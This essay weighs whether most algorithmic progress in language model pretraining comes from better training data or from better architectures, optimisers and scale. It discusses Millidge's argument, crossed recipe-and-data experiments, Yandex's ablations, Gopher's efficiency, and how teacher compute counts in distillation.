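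The gain from utilisation is the least likely to repeat. Utilisation rose from somewhere between 12% and 24% for GPT-2 to 50% for nanochat, so it can at most double from here. Nanochat also trains on a single server, which avoids the slow links, pipeline bubbles and frequent breakdowns of a large cluster.

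## Whether most algorithmic progress is better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best he knows for that view.

Millidge's definition of better data covers much more than deduplication and filtering. He includes text written by other models, worked examples from paid experts, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Even if he is right that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, cleaning web text may have supplied only a small part of the gain.

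### Millidge's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Model designs have changed little. From 2022 to 2024, developers mostly enlarged their models and datasets and kept the same core methods. Millidge's example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with a practically identical architecture and training setup.
2. Training text has changed greatly, and developers now aim it at the skills they test. Llama 2 saw mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 saw vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.
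3. Laboratories spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge can tell.

He concludes that better data explains most of the gain.

The second premise is the least disputed, but it makes the conclusion depend on which test is used. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody measures this. Results from filtering experiments also depend on the test, since filtering helps a lot on school-style questions but not on broad web text. Qwen3's dataset is also bigger than Llama 2's, so some of the difference between the models comes from extra training compute.

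The premise about spending is weaker. A laboratory's budget shows only what it expects to be useful, and Millidge concedes that laboratories spend much more on compute. Expert examples and practice environments are also used mainly in the later stages of training, so they can't explain much of a gain that analysts measured in pretraining.

### How much the models have changed

The first premise has become harder to defend. A reader of Steven Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress listed 15 changes in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Few of these changes have a measured compute saving.

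Sparse experts probably save the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that a model with about 3% of its experts active needs less than a seventh of a dense model's compute at 10²² FLOP. Kimi K2 is even sparser, with 8 of 384 experts active. Notes titled *kimi K2* put its saving at 1.69× over a model with one expert in eight active.

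DeepSeek also changed how it spreads work among the experts. Developers usually add a penalty to the loss when some experts get too many tokens, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3's training instead uses an adjustable bias for each expert, lowering it after steps in which the expert was overloaded and raising it after steps in which the expert was underloaded. DeepSeek credits this method with better performance but gives no compute-equivalent gain where its report describes the method.

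Estimates of the savings from Muon, the training algorithm that Kimi K2 adopted, vary widely. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Muon matched AdamW, the standard algorithm, with 52% of the FLOP, a gain of 1.9×. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon saved 10% to 15% of tokens, a gain of 1.1× to 1.2×. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) tuned ten algorithms with equal care and found that the advantage of Muon and similar algorithms over AdamW shrank from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. It attributes many of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines.

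| Change | Model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts, about 3% active | DeepSeek-V3 | above 7× over a dense model (predicted) |
| Sparser experts, about 2% active | Kimi K2 | 1.69× over one in eight active |
| Muon | Kimi K2 | 1.1× to 1.9× over AdamW |
| Expert balancing without a penalty | DeepSeek-V3 | better performance, no compute figure |
| Predicting several tokens at once | DeepSeek-V3 | better benchmark scores, no compute figure |
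| Compressed attention memory | Both | less memory when running, similar performance |

These gains were measured against different baselines, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. But the gain from sparse experts alone rivals that from the best data filters, and model designs have kept changing. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, activates 16 of 896 experts and replaces ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute in 69 of its 93 layers. Millidge himself saw signs that architectures and training algorithms were starting to contribute more.

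### Old recipes on new text

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. He would bet heavily that better data accounts for most of the improvement.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, comes close to this test. It crosses model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public datasets from the same years. The runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the score was an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

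Those two gains multiply to 44×, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and data, data is worth 12× when it changes first and about 4× when it changes last, which is only slightly more than the recipes' 3.7×.

The experimenters think recipe and data improvements hardly interact, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Even so, the compute gains would multiply only if scores also rose with compute at the same rate for every combination of recipe and data.

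The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The small scale of the experiments also understates what the recipes contribute, because many changes to models exist to keep large runs stable, and that benefit doesn't show up in small runs that would have been stable anyway.

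Yandex, the Russian technology company, ran a related test with far more compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes four runs of a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens each. That is roughly 3.6 × 10²² FLOP per run. Each run kept the previous changes and added one more:

| Configuration | Average score | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0 | |
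| New data | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| New architecture | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| New learning rate and other settings | 69.1 | 0.5 |

Data supplied 64% of the improvement, close to its share in the smaller experiment. The agreement is partly luck, because Yandex measured improvement in points rather than compute and changed the data first. Its baseline architecture, Qwen3-Next, was already a modern sparse design, so the architecture row leaves out the biggest changes since Llama 2. The shares also differ by subject. On MMLU-Pro, in English and Russian, the new data added 2.4 points and the new architecture added 3.3.

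### Better text or better use of it

Hans Gundlach accepts that data brought large savings but doubts that better text explains most of them. He cites Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens, against about 100 billion for the original, a 3× to 4× saving. It matched the smallest with fewer than 10 billion tokens, a saving of about 10×.

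OpenAI could have made much of that saving by using more text of the same quality, repeating it less and sizing the model better. If data and its use together gave a 10× saving, and quality alone gave 2× to 4× (Gundlach's range), then better use gave the remaining 2.5× to 5×.

Repeated training data can increase the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition raised the loss by 2% to 4% in its experiments. Making up for that would take about 1.5 to 2.2 times the compute, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 relating loss to compute.

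But poor use of data can't explain the 12× in the experiment on Patel's site. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so even the oldest web dataset didn't have to be repeated. The experimenters also chose the best model size for each combination. Text quality therefore seems to have mattered more on those ten benchmarks than Gundlach's range suggests, unless one counts only the 4× gain from changing the data last.

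Rephrasing training text is hard to place on either side of Gundlach's distinction. Kimi K2's developers rephrased factual text instead of repeating it. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, was 23.8% with repeated text and 28.9% with ten rephrased versions. *Physics of Language Models* similarly reports that models often couldn't answer questions about a fact even after seeing it 100 times in the same words, but could after seeing it in varied forms. Repeated and rephrased text contain the same facts, so one analyst could reasonably call the gain better data and another a better training method.

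### The case of Gopher

Some gaps in efficiency fit either explanation. The reader who listed DeepSeek's changes also compared the HellaSwag scores of three model families, DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 and Pythia and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. Gopher matched the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader says that none of the three used distillation, hired data contractors or chose training text to raise benchmark scores, and that nothing in the published description of Gopher obviously explains the difference, and therefore credits unpublished methods.

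Byrnes thinks the training text is at least as good an explanation. Gopher's dataset had 4 million books, or 2.1 terabytes of text. That is about 20 times as much book text as in the Pile, which the other two families used. Books made up 27% of the text Gopher was trained on. Gopher's dataset also had 2.7 terabytes of news, while the Pile seems to have had only the news in general web pages. But Byrnes concedes that better-tuned settings could also explain the gap.

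We can't tell from comparing Gopher with Pythia whether data explains the efficiency gap, because the developer changed too. Training Pythia's recipe on Gopher's text would help isolate the effect of the data, but DeepMind has not released the dataset. The oldest models are also the most efficient, which is hard to explain as progress in data or in other methods. On this test, whatever advantage DeepMind had in 2021 was larger than the gain from two years of public progress.

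### Scale as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the measured gain to the Transformer and to changing the ratio of parameters to training text. On this view, old ideas yielded larger gains as developers' budgets rose.

An earlier version of the paper's accounting fell short of the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 by a factor of about 3. Some readers on LessWrong took that gap as the most that data could have contributed. One of the paper's coauthors replied that the paper doesn't claim this, and that it measures progress by loss, which has no simple relationship to task performance. Better data could easily add a factor of 3 when measured by loss and much more when measured by a benchmark.

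Ho thinks data and scale both matter, but isn't sure either fully accounts for the numbers. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, which counts against data as the whole explanation. The scale-dependent account gives 2.23× a year, well below his own guess of 10×. Ho also observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

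The two accounts are compatible, because a better dataset can change how fast a model improves with compute. They differ on what would happen if training budgets were frozen. Gains that depend on growing compute would stop, while gains from better data could continue.

### Why followers catch up

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A follower can train on answers collected through a leading model's public interface, but can't see the model's architecture, settings or training tricks. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those were driving progress.

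This inference is flawed because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good. A follower who trains on them benefits from the leader's methods without learning what they were. Copying a model through its interface would therefore be easy even if the leader's whole advantage came from a secret training algorithm.

Methods also spread in other ways. Yandex built its model from scratch in about six months, using Muon, DeepSeek's expert balancing, and two architecture changes that other developers had published. Patel is right that some knowledge stays private, since Yandex found only one public report with an explicit formula for the best learning rate. But Yandex worked out its own formula, and the new settings added just half a point.

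Kimi K3 doesn't settle whether better data drives most algorithmic progress either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so a follower had come very close to the frontier. Followers would probably catch up quickly if data drives progress, but also if useful methods leak or get published within months. Kimi K3 also had 2.8 trillion parameters and an unusual architecture, which may help explain its rank.

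### Counting the teacher

Distillation and synthetic data can make progress look much faster than it is, because part of the computing happens in another model. In distillation, a small "student" model usually learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up the whole cost. With N and D for parameters and tokens, and S and T for student and teacher, it is roughly

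total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term covers training the student, the second covers running the teacher to produce predictions for the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model with 30 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A student model with 2 billion parameters then learns from it on 1 trillion tokens and matches the teacher's score on a test.

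| What the analyst counts | FLOP | Apparent gain over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10²² | 30× |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 7.2 × 10²² | 5× |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.08 × 10²³ | 3.3× |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 4.32 × 10²³ | 0.8× |

If the student came out two years after the teacher, the first row would suggest that compute needs fell 5.5× a year, the second that they fell 2.2× a year, and the last that they rose.

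The right row depends on the question. A developer who already has a suitable teacher should count only the compute for its predictions, since its training has already been done. If ten students share the teacher, each student's total should include a tenth of the teacher's training compute, or less if the teacher also serves customers. An analyst asking whether the field could have reached this ability with less compute from scratch should count everything, because the student could not have been trained without the teacher.

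In experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge and colleagues found that when a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using the same total compute to train the student directly always gives a lower loss. When a teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss up to some amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. A stronger teacher isn't always better, because a weak student may be unable to imitate it.

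Published training costs often leave out the teacher model. DeepSeek-V3's final training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Only 5,000 of those hours went to post-training, in which DeepSeek-V3 learned reasoning from a model in the R1 series. The published figure doesn't list the cost of training that teacher separately, and it excludes earlier research and experiments. Other leading models may have teachers too. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

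The same accounting works for synthetic text if the cost of generating the text, divided among the models trained on it, replaces the cost of the teacher's predictions.

Patel extends the idea to reinforcement learning, which he describes as a kind of synthetic data generation. The model attempts a task many times, a checker picks out the successes, and training makes those more likely. The compute for these attempts should be counted in the total, whether an analyst classifies the result as data or methods. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that practice tasks would have been useless before there was a way to learn from them, so a gain that needs both has no natural split between data and methods.
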